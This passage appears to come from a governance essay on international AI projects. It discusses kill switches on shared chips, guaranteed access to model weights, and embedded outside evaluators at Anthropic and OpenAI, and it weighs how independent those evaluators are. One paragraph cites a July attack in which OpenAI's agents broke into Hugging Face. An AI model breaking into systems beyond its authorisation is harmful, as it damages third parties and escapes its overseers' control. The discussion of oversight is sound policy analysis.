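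MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept foreign kill switches. He mentions a milder alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. A host that took over would then gain less, but it would keep its own chips and any weights it had copied. He has also become less sure that an international project is desirable, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI safe.

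### Guaranteed access

Partner countries could worry less about the host's promises if they already had the models. Belfield suggests either letting users send requests to a model that stays in the central data center or sending the weights to licensed bodies in each country, much as an enrichment plant ships fuel to nuclear power stations. The host can cut off access to the central model in minutes. A licensed Dutch laboratory with its own copy, for example, could keep working through a dispute, though it would still have to wait for the next model.

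However, each copy gives thieves another target, and the theft of a model that finds software flaws would be especially harmful. Inspectors would have to check that licensed bodies had not passed on the weights or trained dangerous abilities into them. An access guarantee also loses value as AI progress speeds up. Today, a partner with last year's model might be able to repair most of the flaws in its banking software. If the newest model were much better, the partner might be able to repair only a few of the flaws that model could find.

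### Outside inspectors

Anthropic and OpenAI began a small test of inspection in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six team members received company equipment and desks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

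Inspectors who see only finished models may find problems too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders usually test a model. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the attack supports the conclusion.

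The new terms are a clear improvement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an earlier agreement, which made the reviewers work from Anthropic's own report and allowed Anthropic to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. Under the new terms, Anthropic redacted a great deal for the November study of how fast its research was accelerating, but METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers could therefore tell how much they were taking on trust, even though they could not check the evidence.

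In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties that close would have to give up the audit. METR takes no money for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it depends on companies for access and free use of their models.

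Dario Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. But bank supervisors have legal powers, while METR can only report what it finds. In the dispute over the flaw-finding model, an inspector might discover that American agencies were secretly using the model and warn the Netherlands, but could not make the agencies stop.

Inspection would also be harder in a government project. Anthropic was competing for customers and staff when it invited METR in, and expelling the team would damage its reputation with both. A project without rivals would have less to lose by expelling inspectors. If the work were classified, officials could make it a crime to publish the findings, or even to reveal that material had been removed from them. Inspectors would then need a legal right to report to Congress and the partner governments. A partner could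 make its next payment or shipment of equipment depend on receiving those reports, which would give the host a reason to let the inspectors stay.
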